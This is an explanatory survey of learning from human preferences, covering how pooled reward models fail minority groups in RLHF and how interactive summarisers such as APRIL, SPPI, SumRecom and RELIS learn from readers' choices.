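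Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for these effects in a real dataset from the AI company Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful response in the other. The reward models were given no information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25% for one trained on both.

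Researchers trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on a mixture of the two. A developer can therefore detect that something is missing without knowing what it is. Random error would also lower the figure, so a low one doesn't prove that users have different preferences.

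### When one reward model has to fit two groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe their main theorem as an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model. They divide users into groups and measure how far apart two groups' choice probabilities are. With enough data, the single reward model learns the average of these probabilities, weighted by group size. In the 60/40 example, it predicts a 60% chance of choosing A. This is 40 percentage points too low for the newcomers, who always choose A, and 60 points too high for the specialists, who never do. The error is larger for the smaller group because that group has less weight in the average.

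The theorem uses this mismatch to set a minimum on how much the group loses compared with having a model trained for it alone. The minimum increases as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are a weighted sum of bounded features of the text, and that training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. It also assumes that the group differs from the others more than they differ from one another. The theorem shows that a shared model can't be the best model for every group at once, but not that it must serve people badly.

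In one experiment, researchers used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different preferences and varied how much of the data came from each group. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
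| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the two groups were equal in size, one model predicted both groups' preferences fairly well, which suggests that they had much in common. But when one group was twice as large as the other, the model's predictions for the smaller group were slightly worse than chance. Simulated users probably follow their instructions more consistently than people would, so real groups may be harder to tell apart and less sharply opposed.

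Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a separate reward model for each group. Their method assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users' choices, and repeats. The data must therefore record which choices came from the same person. The method then uses all the reward models to train a single language model, aiming each training step at the group currently worst off.

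The new method still trains one shared model, but it can be a much better one. In another experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and cared little about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and cared little about tone. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced short, positive reviews. The groups' priorities differed but didn't conflict, so nobody needed a personal model.

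Where preferences do conflict, protecting the worst-off group can lower the overall mean. For the newcomers and specialists, the policy that best protects the worst-off group shows A about 91% of the time and B about 9%, chosen at random. Each group then gets an average value of 0.91. The specialists do better than if A were always shown, but the overall mean is much lower than the 4 that always showing B would give. It can also be hard to tell which group is worst off. Choices determine only the differences between scores, so one group may look worse off simply because its reward model happens to give lower scores.

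### How far the average can fall

The Borda count result shows that pooled choices can lead to the wrong shared output, but not how bad that output can be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average value of the best possible shared policy to the average value of the policy the method produces. In the 60/40 example, the ratio is 4/0.6, or about 6.7. The 4.6 from personalisation isn't included because distortion compares only shared policies.

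They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each user has their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends on β times the difference in value. A higher β means that people more reliably choose what they value more. At β = 3, a user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 about 95% of the time. At β = 10, they almost never pick the output worth 0.

Under this assumption, people's inconsistency can be useful because it shows how strongly they feel. If we divide the values in the 60/40 example by 10 and set β to 10, specialists still pick B almost every time, but newcomers pick A only 73% of the time because they have little at stake. A's overall win rate drops from 60% to 44%, so pooled training now favours B, the better shared summary. This information is lost when everyone chooses with perfect consistency.

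It isn't always enough, however. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.7 when β is 3 and 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8% of users value one special output at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 95.2% value it at 0 and every other output at 0.01. The special output is worth about five times as much on average, yet it wins only half its comparisons (exactly half if the group sizes are not rounded). This is because a gap of 1 is 100 times as large as a gap of 0.01 but moves the choice probability only about 20 times as far from 50%. The small group's strong preference therefore counts for too little, and no amount of anonymous data can identify the special output.

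Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the limit, even when training can change the model without restriction. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to its starting point, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an output that the finished model will rarely produce. The scores of the remaining outputs then depend mainly on how they did against that one, so they are a poor guide to which of those outputs people prefer.

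Gölz and colleagues found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the theoretical limit in every setting they considered. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other allowed mix beats in more than half of comparisons. But in the original 60/40 example, where everyone chooses consistently, A beats B, so Nash learning also gives everyone A. All these figures are worst cases for specially constructed populations and don't measure how much real users lose.

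### One ranking for many searchers

The best early evidence of the size of real losses comes from web search. In *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz asked 15 people to rate the top 50 results for about ten queries each. Participants rated each result as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to what they personally meant by the query. When several people rated the same results, their ratings agreed 56% of the time.

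The researchers then worked out the best order of results for each person and the best single order for the group. They scored each order by giving 2 points for a highly relevant result and 1 for a relevant one, with less credit further down the list. For the five queries that at least six people had rated, the best group order scored 23% higher than the search engine's own order, and the best individual orders scored 38% higher. *The Potential for Personalization in Web Search* (Dumais, 2016) summarises a larger study in which the improvements were 46% and 70%. So roughly 60–65% of the possible gain could come from a better group order, much as most of the loss in the 60/40 example came from choosing the wrong shared summary.

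The longer study, *Potential for Personalization* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2009), illustrates this with two people who searched for "slr digital camera". On a scale where 1 is the best possible order for that person, the search engine's order scored 0.52 for one and 0.23 for the other. The best shared order scored 0.97 and 0.96. Most of their loss therefore came from the search engine's poor ordering, and very little came from having to share a list.

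With one person in the group, the best shared ranking is by definition perfect. As the researchers added people, the average score fell, because each newcomer pulled the ranking away from what the others wanted. They call the gap between the shared ranking and the individual ones the potential for personalisation. When they used clicks on 44,002 queries instead of ratings, or the similarity between results and the documents on people's computers, the gap also grew with group size. These larger datasets covered groups of up to 23 people, and the gap grew more slowly as the groups got larger. If this pattern holds, a ranking for a million people need not be much worse for each of them than a ranking for a few dozen.

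However, random error in the ratings would produce a similar curve, so even people with identical tastes would seem to lose something by sharing. Some differences were certainly real, since one person searching for "cancer" wanted information about treatments and another wanted the sign of the zodiac. Others are harder to explain. Three people who searched for "Microsoft" all said they wanted information about the company, yet they gave the same rating to only one of the 40 results. They may have had more specific needs that they didn't mention, or rated inconsistently.

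Personalisation achieved only a small part of the potential improvement. Teevan and colleagues built a system that re-ordered search results using people's documents and browsing history. The search engine's order scored 0.57 on average, the purely personal order 0.52, and a combination of the two 0.59. Here, what people had in common was more useful than their personal information, although adding the personal information did improve the results.

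### The argument against averaging, and the reply

Gârbacea's position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that training on everyone's pooled preferences produces a model for an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct, and the minority gets the wrong style every time.

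The argument is strongest when people differ in several ways at once. Suppose there are five independent features, such as length, formality and technical detail, and 60% of people prefer one version of each. A model that follows the majority on all five fully suits only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of its users. The other 92% or so are in the minority on at least one feature, so personalisation could help most users. The same people may also have their preferences outvoted repeatedly. Gârbacea notes that the people who supply preference data are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, while the models serve billions of others.

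Gârbacea also draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the ranking of A and B shouldn't depend on a third option, which Borda count violates in the example with C. The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, as Gârbacea acknowledges, but any way of averaging preferences still gives some people's wishes more weight than others'. A developer who pools choices is therefore deciding whose wishes count more, perhaps without noticing.

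User satisfaction is weak evidence that shared models are good enough. Hundreds of millions of people use these models and seem satisfied, but Gârbacea argues that they have no personalised version to compare with, and that high average satisfaction can hide a dissatisfied minority. Both points are fair, but they don't show that users are losing much.

Two of the paper's other claims are too strong. A reward model trained on pooled data can't distinguish an even split from a population in which nobody cares, because neither produces a gap in scores. But it can distinguish an even split from full agreement, which produces a large gap, although the paper says it can't. The paper also says that personalisation helps minorities without making the majority worse off, which is true only if the system reliably recognises what each person wants. In the example with the tick box that 90% of readers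 answer correctly, specialists get an average value of 9, compared with 10 if everyone gets B. A system that has seen only a few of a person's choices may be wrong much more than 10% of the time.

The main reply to Gârbacea is that averaging does no harm when people mostly agree. In *Beyond the Commons*, an earlier report on their search study, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz found that people disagreed less on some queries than on others, and suggested that a shared ranking might be enough for those. Dumais gives "facebook" as an example, since almost everyone who types it wants the same site.

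Averaging is also harmless when people agree on the order of the outputs and differ only in how much they care. Suppose newcomers value A at 1, specialists value it at 10, and both value B at 0. The variance between users is now about 19 for A, so a shared model will predict individual values badly. But everyone prefers A and pooled training selects it, so nobody loses anything. The squared error that no shared model can remove is therefore a poor measure of harm. The harm depends on whether knowing the user would change the output, and on how much that user would gain from the change.

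One model can serve people who rank whole outputs the same way, even if some hold their preferences more strongly than others. But people who like the same features can still choose different outputs if they weigh those features differently. Nearly everyone likes a summary to be both short and complete. If one reader cares twice as much about length and another cares twice as much about completeness, the first will choose a short version and the second a full one when a summary can't be both.

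## How did early summarisers learn from a single reader's choices?

In the late 2010s, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt built summarisers that start from a generic estimate of what is important and adjust it using one reader's feedback. They asked the reader either to mark the important phrases in a draft summary or to choose the better of two drafts.

### Marking word pairs

In 2017, P.V.S and Meyer, in *Joint Optimization of User-desired Content in Multi-document Summaries*, described a system that asks about pairs of neighbouring words, such as "Oswald shot". Each pair starts with a weight equal to the number of source documents that contain it. The system then selects the sentences that maximise

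total weight = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of pair i, and cᵢ is 1 if the summary contains that pair and 0 if it doesn't. The sentences have to fit a length limit. A pair counts only once even if several sentences contain it, which discourages repetition. This is an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some choices are all or nothing. Here, each sentence is either in the summary or out of it.

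Suppose some articles on the Kennedy assassination contain three useful sentences, and the summary has room for two.

| Sentence | Starting weights | Weights after a specialist's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Oswald shot" 8, "Kennedy died" 7 | 0, 0 |
| B | "Oswald shot" 8, "Dallas police" 5 | 0, 5 |
| C | "Jack Ruby" 6, "Warren Commission" 4 | 10, 10 |

The first draft contains A and C, with a total weight of 25. B and C would total 23, and A and B only 20, because their shared pair, "Oswald shot", counts once. A specialist who reads the draft marks "Jack Ruby" and "Warren Commission" as important. The system raises both to the maximum weight of 10 and sets the draft's other two pairs to 0. B and C now total 25 and A and C only 20, so B replaces A. The new draft still includes the fact that Oswald shot Kennedy, because a pair with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the total but isn't banned.

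This simple version can get stuck, since the reader sees only the pairs that appear in a draft. P.V.S and Meyer therefore tried versions that fill the early drafts with pairs the reader hasn't judged yet. One treats all these pairs alike. Another trains a classifier on the reader's answers and favours the pairs whose importance it predicts with the least confidence.

They tested the system with a simulated user that marked a pair as important if it occurred in one person's reference summary. After ten rounds on the DUC 2004 news articles, the better versions had raised the ROUGE-1 score from 0.374 to about 0.44. The best summary they could build from copied sentences scored 0.470. The simulated user marked only about 15 pairs per topic on these articles, but around 300 to 350 on a set of German educational texts, where summaries are about 500 words long. Gao and colleagues later cited 350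 as a sign of how much work the method requires, but that figure applies only to the long summaries. However, both counts leave out the pairs a reader has to look at and reject.

### How APRIL works

APRIL (Active Preference-based ReInforcement Learning) learns from a reader's choices between whole summaries. Before the reader makes any choices, the version that Gao and colleagues described in 2019 builds a pool of 5,000 candidate summaries, each up to 100 words long, by picking sentences at random from the documents.

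In each round, the reader compares the newer summary from the previous round with one they haven't seen, so ten choices require reading eleven summaries rather than twenty. APRIL picks the new summary that has the least in common with the old one. Gao and colleagues tried 56 combinations of this rule with three others, which favoured candidates with a very different estimated score, candidates similar to many others in the pool, and candidates with an uncertain score. The first rule alone did almost as well as the best combination. Very different summaries are more likely to differ in quality, which makes the choice easier, and comparing them covers more of the pool.

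APRIL then has to estimate how much the reader would like the thousands of candidates they haven't read. It represents each summary y as a list of 200 numbers, φ(y), based on the word pairs that the summary contains. The reader's score for the summary is w·φ(y), the sum of these numbers multiplied by a set of weights w. Training fits the weights to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model. Each choice pushes the weights in proportion to

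(1 − P) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

where P is the probability that the current weights give to the reader's choice. The weight of a word pair rises if only the chosen summary contains it and falls if only the rejected one does. Pairs that occur in both stay the same. The push is strongest when the current weights made the choice look unlikely. A reader who picks a summary that mentions the Warren Commission thus raises the score of every other candidate that mentions it.

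Ten choices are far too few to settle 200 weights. APRIL therefore combines the reader's score with a generic one, h(y), which rewards a summary for covering the documents without repeating itself:

score(y) = 0.5 × h(y) + 0.5 × w·φ(y)

The ranking relies heavily on the generic score. In experiments for the 2018 version, Gao and colleagues found that after ten choices, the reader's part alone ranked the candidates no better than the generic score did. They gave the reader's part a weight of 0.3 after ten choices and 0.7 after 100.

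Each candidate's rank is the number of candidates in the pool with a lower combined score. If there are no ties, the worst of the 5,000 has rank 0 and the best has rank 4,999.

The pool is a tiny sample of the possible summaries. An average DUC 2004 topic has 265 sentences, which can form about 200 million different groups of four. Instead of showing the reader the top candidate from the pool, APRIL searches more widely using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program starts with an empty draft and repeatedly either adds a sentence or stops. The only reward comes at the end and equals the rank of the finished summary. During 3,000 practice runs on summaries from the pool, a small neural network learns to predict how good a summary each partial draft will lead to. APRIL then builds a new summary by favouring the sentences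 that lead to the most promising drafts. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer and happens after the reader has finished answering.

The result is an input-specific policy, a summarising strategy trained afresh for one set of documents. Gao and colleagues chose this design because summarisation is subjective, but it means that nothing APRIL learns about a reader carries over to the next topic. Someone who preferred political background in the Kennedy articles would have to show that preference again for articles about Watergate.

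### How reliable readers' choices are

Gao and colleagues tested whether people can answer such questions by asking 12 people at their university to judge summaries of news articles on two topics. The participants first read two 200-word summaries as background. Each then chose one summary from each of ten pairs and marked all the important word pairs in five further summaries.

People took an average of 43 seconds to make a choice and 102 seconds to mark the word pairs in one summary, where they marked an average of 7.2 pairs. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated choosing at 3.8 for ease of use and marking at 2.4. At these speeds, ten rounds would take about 7 minutes with choices and 17 minutes with word pairs, although later rounds of marking might go faster because the 2017 system asks only about new pairs.

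Choosing is easier for the reader than marking word pairs, but each choice conveys less information. In DUC 2004 simulations with a user who never made mistakes, the 2018 version of APRIL reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.410 after ten rounds of choices, while the earlier word-pair system had reached about 0.44 after ten rounds of marking. The comparison is rough, partly because the word-pair system had to match only one person's reference summary at a time.

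Gao and colleagues also checked how often the participants chose the "right" summary. They gave every summary a quality score from 0 to 10, based on how much it had in common with the reference summaries under three versions of ROUGE. People picked the higher-scoring summary more reliably when the gap in quality was larger. The following formula fits their choices:

P(choosing the higher-scoring summary) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/m))

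This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra number, m, which sets how noisy the choices are. The best fit was m = 2.14.

| Gap in quality | Gap / 2.14 | Predicted share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 61% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.34 | 91% |
| 7 | 3.27 | 96% |

In one pair of summaries about the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas, the gap was 1.03. The formula predicts that 62% of people will choose the better summary, and 7 of the 12 participants (58%) did. In another pair, with a gap of 5.06, it predicts 91%, and all 12 chose the better one.

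The formula treats every departure from the reference summaries as an error, which is strange for a system meant to learn what an individual wants. A specialist who consistently prefers the political background would look unreliable if the reference writers preferred the basic facts. Because nobody in the study judged the same pair twice, the 7–5 split could reflect either indifference or opposite tastes.

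### Why SPPI learned more slowly

Gao and colleagues compared APRIL with an existing method called SPPI (Structured Prediction from Partial Information), which also learns from choices between outputs. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) analysed SPPI's learning procedure and tested it on translation. For each sentence in turn, the system produces two translations, receives feedback on which is better and adjusts its weights slightly.

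Sokolov and colleagues described their translation experiment as adapting a system to a user's style and subject area, but in practice they adapted a system trained on European Parliament proceedings to news commentary. The simulated user judged each translation by its similarity to a reference translation, and the system used one set of weights for all 40,444 training sentences. It needed 115,000 choices to reach its best result. On another task, finding noun phrases, the system started without any training and needed 4.7 million judgements, even with the fastest of the three methods they compared.

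Gao and colleagues traced this slow learning to two ways SPPI wastes readers' choices. First, it tends to present pairs of summaries with a large gap in estimated quality. Readers can choose between these reliably, but their choices mostly separate good summaries from bad ones and do little to identify the best. Second, SPPI uses each choice for a single small adjustment and then discards it. APRIL stores the choices, builds a scorer from them and uses that scorer for thousands of practice runs. It can also fall back on the generic score when a reader makes a mistake.

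APRIL's questions were not ideal either. The 2018 version asked about summaries whose estimated chance of being good was close to 50%. An estimate near 50% can mean that APRIL has little information about a summary, or that the summary is mediocre, in which case more questions about it are pointless. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, separated the two cases by estimating a range of plausible scores for each candidate. Their system asks the reader to compare the current favourite with the candidate that offers the largest expected improvement on it. It also uses the generic score from the first question onwards, whereas APRIL's 2018 version added it only after the last question.

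Simpson and colleagues measured the quality of the top 1% of candidate summaries on a scale where 1 is the best possible ranking. On DUC 2004, the generic score alone achieved 0.597. After 20 simulated choices, the 2018 method reached 0.674 and the new one 0.702. Across the whole pool, however, the new method's scores correlated less closely with the simulated user's, at 0.364 against 0.415 for the 2018 method. This matters little to a reader who wants one good summary, because the order of the bad ones is irrelevant to them.

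### How much the feedback helped

The 2019 experiments used a simulated user that made errors at the rate measured in the study of 12 people. The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores on DUC 2004.

| Choices | SPPI | APRIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.372 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.373 | 0.388 |
| 50 | 0.376 | 0.396 |
| 100 | 0.381 | 0.407 |

When Gao and colleagues gave the reinforcement learner the simulated user's true scores instead of estimates, it reached 0.492. Ten choices therefore closed about 13% of the gap between no feedback and perfect knowledge of the user, and 100 choices closed about 29%. Poor estimates of what the user wanted limited the learner. On DUC 2001, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores was 0.194 without feedback and only 0.319 after 100 choices.

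The noise formula helps gauge the size of these improvements. On the 10-point quality scale, the average ROUGE scores convert to roughly 6.35 without feedback, 6.72 after ten choices and 7.07 after 100. Dividing the 0.37 gain from ten choices by 2.14 gives about 0.17, so the simulated user would prefer the resulting summary to the one made without feedback only about 54% of the time. After 100 choices, this would rise to about 58%.

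One hundred choices are also unrealistic. The reader would have to read 101 summaries of about 100 words each, or some 10,000 words, whereas the ten articles in an average DUC 2004 topic contain fewer than 6,000. Ten choices require about 1,100 words of reading, far less than the articles, but the reader gets only a 100-word summary in return.

Real readers seemed to notice more of a difference than the simulation suggests. Seven people made ten choices on each of three topics, then compared the summary based on their own choices with one made without feedback. The table also shows the average difference in quality between the two summaries, measured against the references.

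| Topic | Preferred the summary made with feedback | Average difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Checkpoint Charlie | 85.7% (6 of 7) | +1.65 |
| Impeachment of President Clinton | 71.4% (5 of 7) | +1.08 |
| John Lennon | 57.1% (4 of 7) | −0.75 |

Readers preferred the summary made with feedback in 15 of 21 comparisons. If they had chosen at random, a result at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the same seven people made all 21 comparisons. In the Lennon case, feedback made the summaries less like the references, yet four of the seven people preferred them. Gao and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between ROUGE and human judgement. It could also reflect personal taste, or chance if the readers had no real preference.

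### Adapting to documents or to a person

These results show that feedback can improve a summary of a given set of documents, but not that the improved summary suits the person who gave the feedback better than it suits anyone else.

The simulated user in the 2019 experiments has no individual taste. Its quality scores are averages over all the reference summaries for a topic, which several people wrote, and its choices follow those scores with some noise added. APRIL therefore learns what the writers, on average, considered important in the topic's documents. This is adaptation to the topic, which a shared model might have managed from the documents alone.

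The comparison with SPPI has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues took six of the summaries APRIL made for the seven readers, two for each topic. Two other people gave SPPI the feedback it used to make six rival summaries. The seven readers then compared the pairs and preferred APRIL's summaries 82% of the time for the Clinton topic, 75% for Lennon and 50% for Checkpoint Charlie. Each summary came from one person's choices, so at least six of the seven judges were rating a summary made for somebody else. Their preferences are good evidence that APRIL makes better summaries than SPPI, but they suggest that much of the benefit doesn't depend on tailoring a summary to its reader.

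In the human evaluation of the 2018 version, all seven judges preferred APRIL's summary to SPPI's on all three topics, although only a simulated user had given feedback. Evidently, a system can please people by learning from reference summaries, without learning anything about those people.

A better experiment would have several readers give feedback on the same documents and then rate one another's summaries without knowing whose was whose. It would also include a summary made without feedback. The ratings below are invented to show how this would work.

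| Reader | No feedback | Newcomer's feedback | Specialist's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Specialist | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Readers give an average of 4.1 to the summary made from their own feedback, 3.5 to the one made from the other person's, and 3.0 to the one made without any. The total improvement of 1.1 then splits into two parts:

general gain = 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5

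personal gain = 4.1 − 3.5 = 0.6

The test with seven readers measured only the total improvement, not how much of it was specific to each reader. If the improvement were entirely general, one reader could give the feedback and everyone else could use the resulting summary.

The test should also show everyone the same pairs during the feedback stage, because people may like a summary when they recognise sentences they have already chosen. APRIL instead showed different summaries to different readers. Each person should rate some summaries twice, to show how much of the personal gain could be chance. The readers should include people who are likely to differ, such as newcomers and specialists, because even a perfect system would show no personal gain among people who all want the same thing.

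*PerSEval* (2024) criticises the earlier measure EGISES for capturing only responsiveness, or how much summaries change from reader to reader. A system could change the summary for every reader in ways that suit none of them, and its personal gain in the experiment above would then be zero.

P.V.S and Meyer came close to this design in simulation. They treated two people who had written reference summaries of the same documents as separate users. On one German topic, three versions of their system reached the best possible score for both writers within four rounds. On a DUC 2004 topic, one of these versions improved the ROUGE-2 score by about 0.1 for one writer but left it below its starting point for the other. The system can therefore move towards different targets from the same documents, which APRIL's averaged user could not show. But P.V.S and Meyer scored each summary only against the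 reference of the writer who had shaped it. Also scoring it against the other writer's reference would have measured the personal gain without new data. Even then, part of that gain might come from chance choices in a writer's reference.

Simpson and colleagues used a more personal target in their question-answering experiments. People who post a question on the website Stack Exchange can mark the answer they accept, so the target reflects the asker's own opinion. For cooking questions, ten simulated choices raised the rate at which the system picked the accepted answer from 48% to 75%. However, the simulated choices depended on how many words an answer shared with the accepted one. Each question also had only one asker, so the experiment can't show whether someone else with the same question would have wanted a different answer.

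### SumRecom

Later systems were designed to ask questions that readers could answer more quickly. *Adaptive Summaries* (2020) lets the reader accept or reject a phrase, rate its importance, and state their confidence. In *SumRecom*, Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak (2024) replaced these ratings with choices between two short phrases, such as "cancer treatment" and "cancer symptoms" for a reader of medical articles.

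SumRecom combines elements of both Darmstadt systems. It groups similar phrases and asks the reader to compare phrases from different groups. A Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a weight for each phrase. An integer linear programme then builds a pool of summaries that contain the highly weighted phrases, and a reinforcement learner produces the final summary. The learner's reward comes from a model of how a subject expert would judge the summaries.

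Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak argue that comparing whole summaries can take more effort than reading the documents. Going by the word counts for DUC 2004, this is true of 100 comparisons but not of ten. Their own method, which has readers compare phrases, is still faster. People took 13 seconds to compare two phrases and 2.3 times as long to compare two summaries.

SumRecom's automatic tests provide little evidence about individual readers, because both the simulated feedback and the reward came from reference summaries. *Towards Personalized and Human-in-the-Loop Document Summarization* (2021), a thesis that describes a similar framework, explains that using reference summaries as feedback was meant to avoid subjectivity in the evaluation. However, a personalised summariser is supposed to handle that subjectivity.

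The comparison with APRIL is also unfair, because it uses APRIL's score from before it received any feedback. On DUC 2004, SumRecom has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.382, against 0.373 for APRIL, but APRIL reached 0.388 after ten choices. For DUC 2002, the paper gives SumRecom's score as 0.372 in one table and 0.572 in others.

In the more relevant test, Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak hired 15 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers read news articles, compared some phrases, and then saw five summaries, one based on their own answers and four general ones. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked their own summary, but 83% did. On average, they rated their satisfaction with these summaries 8.2 out of 10.

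This is a much clearer preference than APRIL's readers showed, but it leaves the same question open. The workers may have liked the summary because it matched their interests, because SumRecom writes better summaries than the four alternatives for any reader, or because it contained phrases they had just been thinking about. Replacing one of the general summaries with one made from another worker's answers would have helped distinguish these explanations.

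## Can one general summariser cope with every topic?

The 2019 argument against a shared model was about both topics and users. The claim about topics is easier to test, because researchers can train a system on some topics and try it on others.

### One reward for all topics

APRIL uses input-specific training, which means it trains a new policy, or summarising strategy, for each set of documents. In cross-input training, developers train one policy on many sets and apply it unchanged to new ones. This takes a lot of data, because the policy has to work for any documents. Input-specific training involves a much smaller search, but its reward has to work for documents that have no reference summaries. Hand-written rewards had given poor results.

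*Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches in a system called RELIS, which learns a single reward from old topics and uses it to train a new policy for each new topic. The reward is a weighted sum of features, most of which compare the summary with its source documents, such as how closely the summary's mix of words matches theirs and what share of their names it mentions. To set the weights, the researchers generated 3,000 random summaries for each training topic and scored them with ROUGE against the reference summaries, then fitted the weights to 100,000 pairs of these summaries with the Bradley-Terry formula.

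RELIS was trained on two of the DUC collections from 2001, 2002 and 2004 and tested on the third. The table shows its ROUGE-1 scores and those of three other systems.

| System | Training | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAPER | New policy for each topic, hand-written reward | 0.324 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| DeepTD | One policy for all topics | 0.287 | 0.316 | 0.336 |
| SRSum | One neural network for all topics, no reinforcement learning | 0.360 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
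| RELIS | New policy for each topic, one learned reward | 0.347 | 0.371 | 0.393 |

RELIS and REAPER use the same learning algorithm, so the difference in their performance comes from the reward. RELIS's single set of weights, learned from other topics, worked better than REAPER's hand-designed reward. On DUC 2004, RELIS also scored slightly higher than APRIL did after ten choices by a simulated reader (0.388), even though RELIS had no feedback on the new topics. Much of what APRIL learned from those choices could therefore be learned from other topics.

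Like DeepTD, SRSum trains once for all topics, yet it matched or beat RELIS on ROUGE-1 every year. DeepTD's low scores alone are therefore not enough to make the case against a shared policy, and Gao and colleagues attribute them to a lack of data. RELIS's main advantage over SRSum was faster training, which took 2 seconds per document set instead of 810, though RELIS then took 34 seconds to summarise a new set, against SRSum's 7.

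Adding features from neural networks that read only the summary, without the documents, made RELIS's reward worse. RELIS's way of comparing a summary with its source carried over between topics, which a fixed list of important words or facts would not have done. Like the much simpler FreqSum, RELIS therefore handled different topics with one rule.

Another system in the comparison, TCSum, learned about topics more directly. Its developers first trained it to sort 1.8 million *New York Times* articles into categories such as health, politics and business. This raised its ROUGE-1 score on DUC 2004 from 0.357 to 0.383. The extra articles may have helped in other ways, but the result suggests that a shared model can learn to recognise a topic and adjust to it.

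Gao and colleagues also proved a limit on RELIS's errors. Suppose the learned reward misplaces any summary by at most ε places in the ranking of all possible summaries, and that, after enough training, the policy's summaries are on average at most δ places below the top of the learned ranking. Then they are on average at most ε + δ places below the top of the true ranking.

The proof assumes that each set of documents has one true ranking of summaries, but users can rank them differently. If a newcomer and a specialist rank the same summary 1,000 places apart, any shared ranking misplaces it by at least 500 places for one of them.

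### Rewards learned from people

RELIS learned to favour summaries that score well on ROUGE, which may not be the ones people prefer. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used human ratings instead. The data covered 500 news articles with five summaries each, and five crowd workers had rated every summary. The researchers averaged each summary's ratings and trained a small neural network to predict which of two summaries had the higher average. The network's input came from BERT, an existing language model that they left unchanged.

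The learned reward correlated with the ratings at 0.505, compared with 0.290 for ROUGE-1, even though it used no reference summary. The researchers then used it to train two summarisers. Five people rated extracts from 30 articles from 1 to 3, and the system trained with the learned reward averaged 2.52, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. Three people also rated 20 pairs of rewritten summaries. The summary from the learned reward had the higher average rating in 75% of pairs, and the one from a ROUGE reward in 15%.

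These evaluations were small and used only news articles. Böhm and colleagues also gave their extractive system a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, which suits news but would make little sense for a novel. Still, one reward based on average ratings improved summaries of articles it hadn't been fitted to.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried pooled preferences on a much larger scale. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the post's author. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and about 65,000 of these comparisons went into the published dataset. The researchers used RLHF on the labellers' choices to train one summariser for all posts.

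Labellers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. The correction matters because people differ over how much detail is worth the extra reading.

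Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. However, the researchers had trained the labellers to judge as they did, by how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can't read it. The high agreement shows that people can learn to apply a common standard, but is weak evidence that they would want the same summaries for themselves.

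The most relevant test was on news articles, which the models summarised without further training on news. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. The reward model also worked on news, agreeing with labellers' choices between summaries 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

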